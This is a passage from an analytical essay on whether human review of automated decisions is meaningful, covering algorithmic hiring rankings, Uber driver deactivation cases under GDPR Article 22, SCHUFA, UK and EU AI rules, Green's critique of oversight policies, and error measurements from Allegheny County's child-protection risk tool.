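A recruiter who reads the top 50 files carefully probably meets the three conditions for those 50 people. For the other 950, the more natural reading is that the software made the decision, because a recruiter who knows only that somebody came 400th has not analysed any other information about her. An employer might argue that a person was involved in every rejection, since the recruiter saw the whole ranking and decided to stop at 50. A regulator or court may have to settle the point.

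Colorado repealed its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement covers tools that "materially influence" important decisions, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act*, so a recruiter's involvement doesn't by itself put a ranking tool outside the law. People have no right to opt out, but they can get meaningful human review after an adverse outcome. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says adverse outcomes include decisions that materially reduce someone's access to an opportunity. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 if the state's attorney general finishes the required rules by then.

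Colorado's approach suits the applicant in 51st place better, since she can have a person review her case. But she has to ask, and most people who get a form rejection don't know where they ranked.

### Are recruiters any better without software?

Employers can reasonably reply that the old method was not especially fair. In a field experiment published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan found that résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Recruiters also get tired and may disagree with each other about the same résumé. *Computer says 'no'* (2023) describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated screening cut the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with human recruiters.

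This is a good argument for testing software against the recruiters it would replace, but it doesn't show that the software an employer has bought is less biased than its recruiters. Pisanelli studied only one simple language model and one kind of bias, and the three models that Wilson and colleagues tested strongly favoured white candidates. Without AI, their participants chose about evenly between white and non-white candidates, though people who know they are in a study may be more careful than recruiters at work.

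The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that human review makes the software safe. If recruiters are too biased and inconsistent to screen applicants themselves, they are unlikely to be good at spotting a biased ranking. An employer could answer that people and software make different mistakes and can catch each other's. That is possible, but the employer has to show that its recruiters see the files the software got wrong.

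Shared software can also repeat the same mistake across employers. When employers judge independently, an applicant whom one of them undervalues can try the next. If a qualified applicant has a 10% chance of an interview at each of 100 such employers, the chance that all 100 reject her is about one in 38,000. If they all use a ranking that undervalues her in the same way, 100 rejections could be very likely. Mobley's record therefore looks suspicious, but how suspicious depends on his normal chances. If they were 3% per application, about one applicant in 21 would get 100 rejections in a row even from employers judging independently. Workday also says that its customers configure the features differently, which would make their mistakes less alike.

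### Reading some of the rejected applications

An employer can find out what its ranking misses by having recruiters read a random sample of the applications below the cut-off. In the earlier example, 70 of the 950 applicants whose files go unread are strong, so 50 of those files chosen at random should include about four strong applicants. The employer should mix these files with the top 50 and hide the ranks until the recruiters have recorded their opinions. Otherwise the recruiters may mark down the sampled applicants because they know the software ranked them low.

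One vacancy gives only a rough estimate. If the employer finds four strong applicants among 50, there could be anywhere from about 20 to 180 among the 950. If it did the same for 20 similar vacancies and found 80 strong applicants among 1,000, it could estimate that the software misses roughly 60 to 90 per vacancy. An employer that doesn't have time for extra reading could open the top 40 files and ten at random, and collect the same evidence more slowly.

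The recruiters should invite any strong applicants they find. If the sample contains many, the employer should read further down the list or change the tool. It should also check whether the software disproportionately misses people from one group, which requires information that many employers may not keep. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert could not analyse age because the case data did not include it. Lin suggested using graduation years instead when the parties were working out whom to notify, and an auditor could do the same.

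Even with sampling, only the software would assess about 900 of the applicants in the example. But the employer could tell them about the software and let them correct mistakes, as a university could with the applicants it scores. It could also tell them how often recruiters disagreed with the ranking when they checked it, and let them ask for a person to review their application. It should do this before filling the job, because a recruiter who finds a strong applicant afterwards can offer her only the next vacancy.

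## Dismissed Uber drivers and the law on human involvement

When Uber closes a driver's account, it calls this deactivation, but for someone who lives off the app it amounts to dismissal. Four drivers took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where the company has its European headquarters, after it accused them of fraud and closed their accounts. Uber replied that its employees had made the decisions. The court therefore had to decide how much a person must do before a decision counts as theirs.

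### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber's fraud software, ERAF, applied dozens of rules to detect suspicious activity, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary on the case by the law firm BDK Advokati. A signal could temporarily block the account, and it also went to a risk team in Kraków, Poland, whose staff were supposed to investigate by hand. Internal protocols required them to consider information beyond what the software provided before confirming or ruling out fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, Uber permanently closed an account only if two members of the team agreed.

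As described, this procedure was respectable and more thorough than the checks in several of the earlier cases, but the drivers saw little of it. Uber sent each driver a message saying that it had closed the account for fraud and that the decision was final. Only one of the four messages described what the driver had supposedly done.

In 2021 a district court accepted that people had taken a real part in the decisions. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023, according to Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers where one member advised the drivers' lawyer.

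### What the court found missing

The appeal judges held that Uber had not shown its employees' role to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the outcome, or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The court also saw no evidence that anyone had contacted three of the drivers or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court had no examples or figures for drivers whose fate depended on a conversation with the team after a temporary block.

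The fourth driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the judges found it plausible that a person had really intervened.

The court decided that a company relying on human review has to show what the review did. It did not find that the employees in Kraków never opened the files, or decide whether the drivers had committed fraud. Uber said afterwards that the court had failed to recognise its "robust processes", and that the rulings concerned only a few drivers in specific circumstances. The second point is fair, since three cases can't show how the team treated every driver. But Uber was in the best position to show this, for instance by reporting how often the team had cleared a driver whom the software had flagged.

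An interview is a reasonable but imperfect sign of real review. An employee could phone a driver and ignore everything he said, or could spend hours on location and payment records without phoning him. An interview helps because the driver may know something the records leave out. If the software flags a driver for long detours he took because a bridge was closed, two employees who read the same trip log could both miss the reason. Similarly, a second officer who compares the same two faces adds little to the first officer's review.

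The drivers had also asked Uber to explain the software. Uber refused, saying that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help people get round its fraud checks. That worry is reasonable, but the court said Uber could give part of the information and withholding all of it was disproportionate. It wanted Uber to disclose the factors behind the decision and their general weight, in enough detail for drivers to understand the reasons.

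In October 2023 a district judge found that Uber still had not complied in the case of two drivers. According to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, the company had supplied only more information about the human review that the higher court had already dismissed. By then, penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. Uber settled with one driver, a Mr Iftimie, after apologising and admitting a mistake, according to Tech Newsday's *Uber driver successfully challenge automated decision-making in court*.

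### Suspensions that nobody reviewed

In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over an earlier stage of the process. The case began in 2020 with a complaint to CNIL, the French data protection regulator, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that software suspended drivers on suspicion of fraud and suspended or permanently removed those with low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) notes that the authority also found that Uber had failed to tell drivers about them. The conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

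Uber is appealing. It says that the suspensions were brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2026). The claim about deactivations contradicts the authority's finding on low ratings, so the appeal may have to settle a question of fact as well as law.

Uber also says that it deactivated 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021, according to Kaamel's *Uber Fined Nearly €825 Million Over Automated Driver Deactivations*. If that is right, an hour's conversation with each driver would have taken one employee a little over three weeks. The time required was therefore a poor reason not to talk to these drivers, though fraud suspensions may have been far more numerous.

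### What "solely automated" means

Both cases rest on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. The article gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them.

Losing an Uber account clearly meets the second condition. In a linked case, the Amsterdam court held that small decisions can also meet it when taken together. Uber's software sets the price of every ride, and although no single price matters much, a driver who gets 50 cents less on each of 5,000 rides a year loses €2,500.

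The right has exceptions. A company may let software decide alone if this is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Human review therefore has two legal functions. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by LOTI and Shoosmiths for London's councils, distinguishes them under the similar British rules. If a person reviews a case before the decision is made, the decision may not count as solely automated, in which case the rules on automated decisions do not apply. Where they do apply, review after the decision is one of the safeguards they require.

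Guidelines from European regulators require the reviewer in the earlier kind of review to play more than a symbolic part and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a commentary on the Uber rulings, explains these requirements. The guidelines set no minimum time for reviewing a case and no expected rate of overrides.

A weakness of Article 22 is that its protections apply either fully or not at all. The Amsterdam court held that people have a right to an explanation of the software only if the decision was solely automated. Metikoš objects that people have just as much interest in an explanation when a person makes the final decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part in it. Austria's regulator had taken a wider view of this right in 2020.

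The interview gave the fourth driver better treatment than the others, but it also removed the driver's right to learn how the software had worked. To argue that the review was a formality, a driver in this position may need to know how the software influenced the decision, but he can demand that information only if the review was a formality.

### When a score is already the decision

Two organisations can also split a decision, with one calculating a score and an employee of the other acting on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this arrangement in *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about the German credit-scoring agency of that name. Biber (2024) recounts in *Between Humans and Machines* that a person with a negative score asked SCHUFA in 2018 how it had reached the result. The agency described only the basics of its method and treated the rest as a commercial secret.

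SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions, since it was the lender that accepted or refused the customer. The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise the customer could be left without protection. The lender could say that a member of its staff had decided, and would not know how the agency calculated the score. The agency would know, but could say that it had not made any decision.

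The ruling makes a token employee at the lender a much weaker defence, but it leaves open how heavily a lender must rely on a score to meet the "strongly" test. If a bank refuses nearly everyone with a low score, it may be relying heavily on the score, or its staff may have seen unpaid debts in those applicants' files.

It is also unclear how far the ruling applies within a single company. Uber ran the software and employed the reviewers, so it could explain the score, and the gap that worried the court did not exist. The court's concern that organisations might evade Article 22 still applies to Uber. Hennis points out that an organisation can't pass its duty under Article 22 to the firm that supplied its software. After *SCHUFA*, the supplier may also have its own duty.

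In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court considered the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of the procedure and principles that the credit agency had actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the agency could, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency believed that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it had to give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which would weigh her interest in the explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

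Such an explanation could help a driver. If Uber told him that 14 trips on two evenings had triggered the flag, and that fewer than ten would not have, he would know which trips to account for. He still would not know whether ten suspicious trips are a good reason to dismiss a driver. For that he needs a justification in Babic and colleagues' sense, which a description of the model can't provide.

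### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the European Union but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of cases.

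The Act also changes what happens when a decision fails the test. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions, with tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. The main reason to add a token reviewer in Britain is therefore to avoid these safeguards, whereas an organisation in the European Union might add one to avoid a prohibition.

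Some employers avoid them without meaning to. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, spoke to 30 employers about recruitment between March 2025 and January 2026. It concluded that many employers using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The government has asked the ICO for a code of practice, but the code will be non-binding guidance, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Minister for Digital Government and Data* (2026).

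On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for stronger safeguards, writing that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. This standard is demanding because a member of Uber's risk team who opens a case that software has flagged as fraud starts with the machine's conclusion, even if he is free to reject it.

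Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. Uber's two employees had formal power to clear a driver, but the judgment does not indicate how long they had for each case.

The ICO was less worried than the committee. It told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. On reviewers, the two positions are compatible, because a court could already interpret "meaningful" to exclude someone who lacks information or independence. The committee's approach would spare a dismissed worker the expense of going to court to establish this. Its report gives the example of AI monitoring at work that led to unsubstantiated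 disciplinary action, according to Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) in *AI & Human Rights*. The government had made no commitments when its deadline to reply passed in November, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

### Rules that apply even when a person decides

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop its output where appropriate. A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

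High-risk systems include those that employers use to monitor workers or decide on dismissals. A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for these systems to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028.

Adding a reviewer does not generally take such a system outside the Act. A developer can argue that its system only does preparatory work and is therefore not high-risk, but that argument fails if the system profiles people, and the Amsterdam court found that Uber's did. Uber might have a better argument if programmers wrote all of ERAF's dozens of rules by hand. The Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so the software might not count as AI, although Article 22 would still apply to it.

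A more practical worry is that an organisation will appoint an overseer with little chance of succeeding. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop* that the Act requires someone who can override the system, but the arrangements around that person penalise them for doing so. Article 14 also assumes that knowing about automation bias helps people resist it, and Ben Green's survey of oversight policies found that such rules often rely on people doing more than the evidence suggests they can.

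The EU's Platform Work Directive is aimed at companies like Uber. It is best known for its presumption that platform workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, and its rules on algorithms also protect self-employed drivers.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must give a proper answer within two weeks. The people who oversee the software must have competence, training and the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. None of the other laws protects reviewers so explicitly.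 This protection matters because reviewers can fear for their jobs, as a case manager at naviHealth did when patients stayed longer than the model projected.

These rules would have given the drivers in the Amsterdam litigation much of what they sought, but most of them worked in Britain, where the directive does not apply.

### What a company gains from a token reviewer

The table compares the four laws from the point of view of a company that wants its software to make decisions and is considering paying someone to approve them.

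| Law | When it applies | What it asks of the reviewer | What a token reviewer gains the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Software alone makes a decision with serious effects | Authority and competence to change the decision, and a part in it that is more than symbolic | If nobody exposes the formality, escape from the prohibition and from the duty to explain the software |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Involvement that is meaningful, taking account of how much profiling decided the outcome | If nobody exposes the formality, escape from the duties to inform, hear and review |
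| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The system is high-risk, with duties from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understanding of the system, awareness of automation bias, and power to override or stop it | No exemption, but an appearance of compliance |
| Platform Work Directive | Software makes or supports decisions about platform workers, under national laws due by December 2026 | To take any decision to suspend or close an account, with training, authority and protection from reprisals | A person who has nominally decided, but no escape from written reasons or a review |

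Suppose a platform's software produces 600 fraud flags a day, and two employees must both approve each one. Working eight hours without breaks, each employee has 48 seconds per driver. The records would show that two trained people with full authority had agreed in every case. A court that looked only at the procedure might accept this, as the district court accepted Uber's description in 2021, but a court that asked what the employees had learned about each driver probably would not.

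A company could also use real reviewers in ways that make little difference. It might let software suspend accounts immediately and have people investigate a month later, after a driver has missed his rent. Or it might give the reviewers a summary written by the software, so that they consider the whole file they receive but never see the evidence that would clear the driver.

Laws that apply whether or not a person took part give companies less reason to do this. Colorado's hiring law takes that approach, while California's, like Article 22, depends on whether a human was really involved. Under the wider approach, a careful employer who glances at a score has the same duties as one who obeys it. For a decision as serious as dismissal, that burden seems worth accepting, because a careful employer can give written reasons with little effort.

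### A lawful dismissal can still be unjustified

Article 22 concerns how a decision was made and leaves most questions about its grounds to other laws. Suppose a platform removes every driver whose average rating falls below 4.6, and passengers tend to give lower ratings to drivers with foreign accents. A well-trained employee with the authority to keep accounts open interviews a driver with a foreign accent, listens to what he says, checks that his average really is 4.5, and closes his account. The decision would probably pass the test of human involvement, but he has lost his work partly because of passengers' prejudice. The review did not help him because the employee took the rating rule for granted, though discrimination law might if he could prove what had happened.

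The evidence also has to be strong enough for the penalty. In an example with invented costs, a fraud flag is right 60% of the time. Suspending an innocent driver for two days costs the driver €300, and leaving a guilty one active for that time costs the company €600. By the earlier threshold formula, suspension is worthwhile if the probability of fraud exceeds 300 / (300 + 600), or 33%. Dismissing an innocent driver costs the driver €15,000 while looking for other work, and wrongly keeping a guilty one costs the company €5,000 before it catches the driver again. Dismissal therefore requires a probability above 15,000 / (15,000 + 5,000), or 75%. The same flag can justify a short suspension but not a dismissal, unless an investigation finds more evidence.

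This partly defends what the Dutch authority fined Uber for. If a fraud is draining money by the hour, or a passenger reports an assault, waiting for an employee to become free may be worse than letting software block the account at once. But the calculation counts a driver's loss the same as the company's, and €300 can matter much more to the driver. A platform that wants automatic suspensions could review them within hours and repay the lost earnings of everyone it clears. Paying for its false alarms would give it a reason to reduce them.

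A dismissal can also be unlawful even when the driver deserved it. If a driver really did invent trips, but two employees removed him without reading his file, he can hardly complain that he deserved to keep his account. But the company would have treated an innocent driver the same way, so it was right only by luck and can't claim to have had good grounds. Other drivers have reason to object to that procedure, even if he doesn't.

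Some judges think a person has to decide, however good the software is. In 2019 an administrative court in Lazio, Italy, considered an algorithm that had sent thousands of teachers to the wrong posts. The court held that even a perfect automated procedure could never fully replace a human official's inquiry and judgement, as Biber recounts. This is close to Susienka's view about life-altering decisions, and it faces the same objection about accuracy.

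The case for involving a person in dismissals can rest on more ordinary grounds. A driver often has information that the software lacks, and somebody has to hear it. A person can also forgive. Biber mentions that people can overlook trivial mistakes, such as a wrong date on a benefits form. A driver who broke a rule through a misunderstanding may likewise deserve a warning, even though the software was right about what he did.

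To justify dismissing the three drivers who won in court, Uber would have had to tell them which trips looked fraudulent and hear their answers. Someone able to clear them would then have had to find those answers inadequate and explain why in terms another person could check on appeal. The Amsterdam court found that the interview with the fourth driver was enough human involvement. Whether that dismissal was fair depends on whether anything the driver said could have changed the outcome, which the court did not have to decide.

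## How to test whether a review procedure does any work

Laws that require human review seldom require evidence that it improves decisions. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policy documents from around the world, including laws, official guidance and manuals for American risk tools. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green concludes that people cannot reliably do the checking these policies expect of them, and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable.

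He bases the first conclusion mainly on research into how people use algorithmic advice. People often override good advice and accept bad advice. Explanations can make them trust a model more even when it is wrong, and automation bias persists after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. Part of the difficulty is inherent in the task, since an agency typically adopts a model because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes.

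Austria's public employment service illustrates the second conclusion. It praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get, using those qualities to justify it. When the public objected, the service described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff would check. If something goes wrong, the staff can become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they had little control over. Green cites Detroit's police chief, who blamed Robert Williams's wrongful arrest on sloppy investigators, although the department's leaders had chosen the facial recognition technology.

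The first conclusion has exceptions. Green mentions child-protection workers who overrode many wrong scores, and the radiologists in the MASAI trial did not simply defer to the software. The second conclusion doesn't depend on reviewers being bad at their job. Better checks on matches will not satisfy someone who thinks the police should not use facial recognition at all, and they could make the technology harder to oppose.

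### Approval before use

Green wants governments to rely on institutional oversight instead, in two stages. First, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate, fair and open to inspection, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual discretion. If staff are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show that they can do so, first through experiments with laypeople, then with practitioners, and later by monitoring real decisions. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would approve or reject the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar rule since 2018, requiring city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology.

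Green would presume that human oversight does not work until an agency proves otherwise. His own proposal has trouble meeting that standard, because he offers precedents for it but no evidence that they have prevented harm. He also accepts that involving the public properly is an unsolved problem. A council could approve a bad tool, and its vote would probably give the tool more legitimacy than a reviewer's signature does.

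Since 2016, workers at the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have seen a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. The county commissioned an ethical analysis before it introduced the tool and an independent evaluation afterwards, according to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). Even so, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that a technical fault gave workers some wrong scores for about the first year and a half. The county had done only part of what Green recommends, but no approval before launch could have caught a fault that appeared only in live data. It did help that the county disclosed the fault and let outside researchers study what had happened.

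A proper test of Green's proposal would compare cities that require approval with similar cities that don't. Researchers could count how many plans each council rejects or changes, and how many serious faults later emerge in the tools it approves. If councils approve everything, they are rubber-stamping too. The proposal also has two limits that this test would not address. It covers only governments, so it would not help an Uber driver or a job applicant graded by Workday's software. And a council that approves a tool in general will not hear one person's explanation of why the tool was wrong about her.

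### When review adds more errors than it removes

An institution can find out whether review makes its decisions more accurate by measuring three rates. For a yes-or-no decision, let e be the share of the model's outputs that are wrong, d the share of those wrong outputs that reviewers override, and f the share of correct outputs that they override. Overriding a wrong output corrects it, and overriding a correct one creates an error. Then:

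error after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they add. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch half of its errors. If they also override 5% of its correct outputs, the error rate rises to 7.25%. If they override only 2%, it falls to 4.4%. In 1,000 cases, the reviewers fix 25 errors in both examples but add about 48 in the first and 19 in the second.

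Review therefore reduces errors only if d / f is greater than (1 − e) / e. The table applies this to reviewers who always catch half of the errors.

| Model's error rate (e) | How many times likelier reviewers must be to override a wrong output than a correct one | Value of f above which review adds errors | Error rate after review if f is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 12.5% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% | 6.8% |
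| 5% | 19 | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The same reviewers who remove almost half of the worst model's errors more than double the number of errors when they review the best model. Review therefore becomes harder to defend on accuracy alone as models improve. At the other extreme, 93% of the fully automated fraud accusations from Michigan's MIDAS system were wrong, so an official who withdrew accusations at random would have reduced the number of mistakes.

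In practice, d and f are unlikely to stay the same as a model improves. Reviewers who trust it more will probably override fewer correct outputs but may miss more errors, especially if the remaining errors are harder to see.

The formula also gives every error equal weight. Suppose an insurer's software recommends 1,000 denials, 5% of them wrong, and doctors override half of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. About 25 patients get care they were entitled to, and about 48 get care they were not. The review increases the total number of errors, but it is still worthwhile if a wrongful denial is more than 1.9 times as bad as an unnecessary approval. Institutions should therefore measure d and f separately for each kind of error and for each large group of people.

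An agency can also compare its reviewed decisions with those its staff would make without the model. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of effective oversight. At the lowest, people take over when the AI system fails. At the next, they detect its errors. At the highest, called synergy, people and AI together do better than either would alone. If staff would be wrong 4% of the time without the model, an agency with a 4.4% error rate using the model and reviewers has improved on the model alone, but would make fewer mistakes without it.

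### Planted errors, blind reviews and outcomes

An institution can measure d directly by giving reviewers some outputs that it knows are wrong. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this in two experiments, reported in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants judged defendants with the help of a supposed AI system, and its incorrect advice swayed their judgements.

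An agency can run a similar test on its own staff with closed cases, so that nobody suffers if a reviewer misses an error. The planted errors should be mistakes the model has made, because invented ones may be too obvious. Most of the test outputs should be correct, both to measure f and because frequent errors may make reviewers unusually alert. Staff should know that the agency tests them, but not which cases are tests.

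Measuring f precisely enough takes many more cases. If reviewers override two of 100 correct outputs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, a range that includes both of the earlier examples. If e is 5% and d is 50%, an agency that observed a rate of 2% would need about 3,000 correct outputs to be confident that the true rate was below the limit of 2.6%.

An agency can also test review with less effort by checking the overrides reviewers make in their ordinary work. In a yes-or-no decision, review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the overrides are right, so the agency can find out whether review helps by investigating only the overridden cases. To find out how many errors the reviewers missed, it also has to investigate outputs they accepted.

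Blind second review is one way to test a review procedure. Another person decides a random sample of cases without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer makes mistakes too, so the number of disagreements is not the number of errors in the first review. Suppose the first reviewer accepted 1,000 outputs, of which 25 are wrong, and the second reviewer is right 90% of the time. She will disagree with about 120 of the outputs, and she will be wrong in about 98 of those cases. Somebody with better evidence has to settle the disagreements, perhaps by speaking to the person the decision is about.

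An agency can also ask reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the output. Green cites research in which this step improved people's use of algorithms. The step also leaves a record of each time a reviewer changed her mind, and later evidence may show whether she was right to change it.

An outcome audit compares decisions with what happened afterwards. This works well for breast screening, but in other fields the decision may hide or alter the outcome. An employer never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed, and a caseworker's visit may prevent the harm that the model predicted. Sampling helps when outcomes are hidden, as with insurers' unappealed denials and employers' unread applications. But an audit can't be better than the outcome it measures, so patients' later bills are a poor check on whether a model has recognised their needs.

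None of these methods suits a decision with no right answer, such as whom a selective university should admit. Lee and colleagues point out that most research on people's use of algorithms compares decisions against a known correct answer. Their experiment with admissions officers doesn't need one, but it can't show whether the officers choose well.

### What override rates and times leave out

Institutions often cite the override rate, or how often reviewers disagree with a model, because it is easy to collect. Green notes that some official guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the model too often. The table shows why an override rate reveals little by itself. Three teams each review 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each team overrides 50.

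| | Wrong outputs overridden | Correct outputs overridden | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Team B | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Team C | 2 | 48 | 96 |

All three teams override 5% of outputs. Team A is perfect, team B achieves nothing, and team C nearly doubles the number of errors, which is about what random overrides would do. A regulator who required a minimum override rate would give reviewers a reason to behave like team C. Similarly, Green argues that if an agency expects its staff to override a model often because the model is unreliable, the agency should improve it or stop using it.

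The time reviewers spend on each case is better evidence that a procedure is bad than that it is good. A reviewer issuing one denial a second, as alleged at Cigna, can't properly read the cases. But a reviewer might spend an hour justifying an output she never doubted, or need only ten seconds to notice that a form describes an amputee's feet as healthy.

Signatures have the same weakness. A legal commentary on Mondaq distinguishes a written control from the mechanism that makes it work and from the evidence that it worked. An approval record may show that somebody approved an output without showing what information they had or why they agreed. A more useful record would include the evidence the reviewer consulted and anything that counted against the output.

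### Wrong scores at a child-protection hotline

The fault in Allegheny County's software was accidental, but it worked as a planted-error test. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, point out that deliberately running such a test on real reports of child abuse would have been unethical.

The county's tool uses records such as a family's earlier contact with child welfare to give each report a score from 1 to 20. It labels some of the highest-risk reports as mandatory to investigate, and workers need a supervisor's approval to skip those investigations. Because of the fault, the software sometimes treated information in the records as missing and recorded a zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports and compared them with those workers had seen.

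The workers investigated 66% of all the reports labelled mandatory, but 57% of those that should not have had the label. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose risk the tool had understated and about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often justified, since after an investigation the county provided services to more than half of the families with understated scores, but to only 15% of the others in that range. Workers were less successful with overstated scores, except at the top of the scale.

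The workers heard the calls and could look at the original records, so they could have reached decisions closer to the corrected score by giving the tool's score little weight, without noticing the fault. But they did not ignore the tool altogether. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have qualified as mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%.

These figures also show why an institution must define an error before it uses the formula. For labels that were wrong, d was 43%. But workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels, so they must have overridden more correct labels than wrong ones unless about two in five labels were wrong. That many errors is unlikely, because most displayed scores were right or nearly right. Overriding a correct label isn't necessarily a mistake, though, because the aim isn't to follow the corrected score. A worker may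 have good reason not to investigate a high-scoring family, for example if the county investigated it recently.

The good results may not last, because the workers in this period had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, the decisions of less experienced hotline workers follow the scores more closely than those of senior colleagues who had worked without the scores. Closer agreement isn't necessarily worse, but an agency with high staff turnover should repeat its tests.

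Case-by-case review also did not fix the software, which kept producing wrong scores while workers made better decisions about some families. Gaube and colleagues therefore recommend separate layers of oversight, in which one person checks individual outputs as they appear and others look for patterns across many cases and can change the system.

### Allegheny's racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked whether the hotline workers reduced or increased the tool's racial disparities. They compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Under that policy, 71% of the Black children and 51% of the white children would have been investigated, a gap of 20 percentage points. The workers, who could see the scores, investigated 61.8% and 52.8%, a gap of 9 points. From observing and interviewing 13 caseworkers and supervisors, the researchers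 concluded that workers had narrowed the gap by considering each report as a whole and accounting for what the tool could not.

The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the tool never decided alone. Its size also depends on the cut-off. Among cut-offs from 10 to 20, 15 produced the second-largest gap, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off.

In April 2022 the county told the researchers that the data they had used contained errors, such as multiple children sharing an identification number, and sent them a corrected set. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

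| | Original data | Corrected data |
|---|---|---|
| Racial gap if the tool had decided alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
| Racial gap in workers' decisions with the tool | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Racial gap in workers' decisions before the tool | 11.3 points | 7.8 points |
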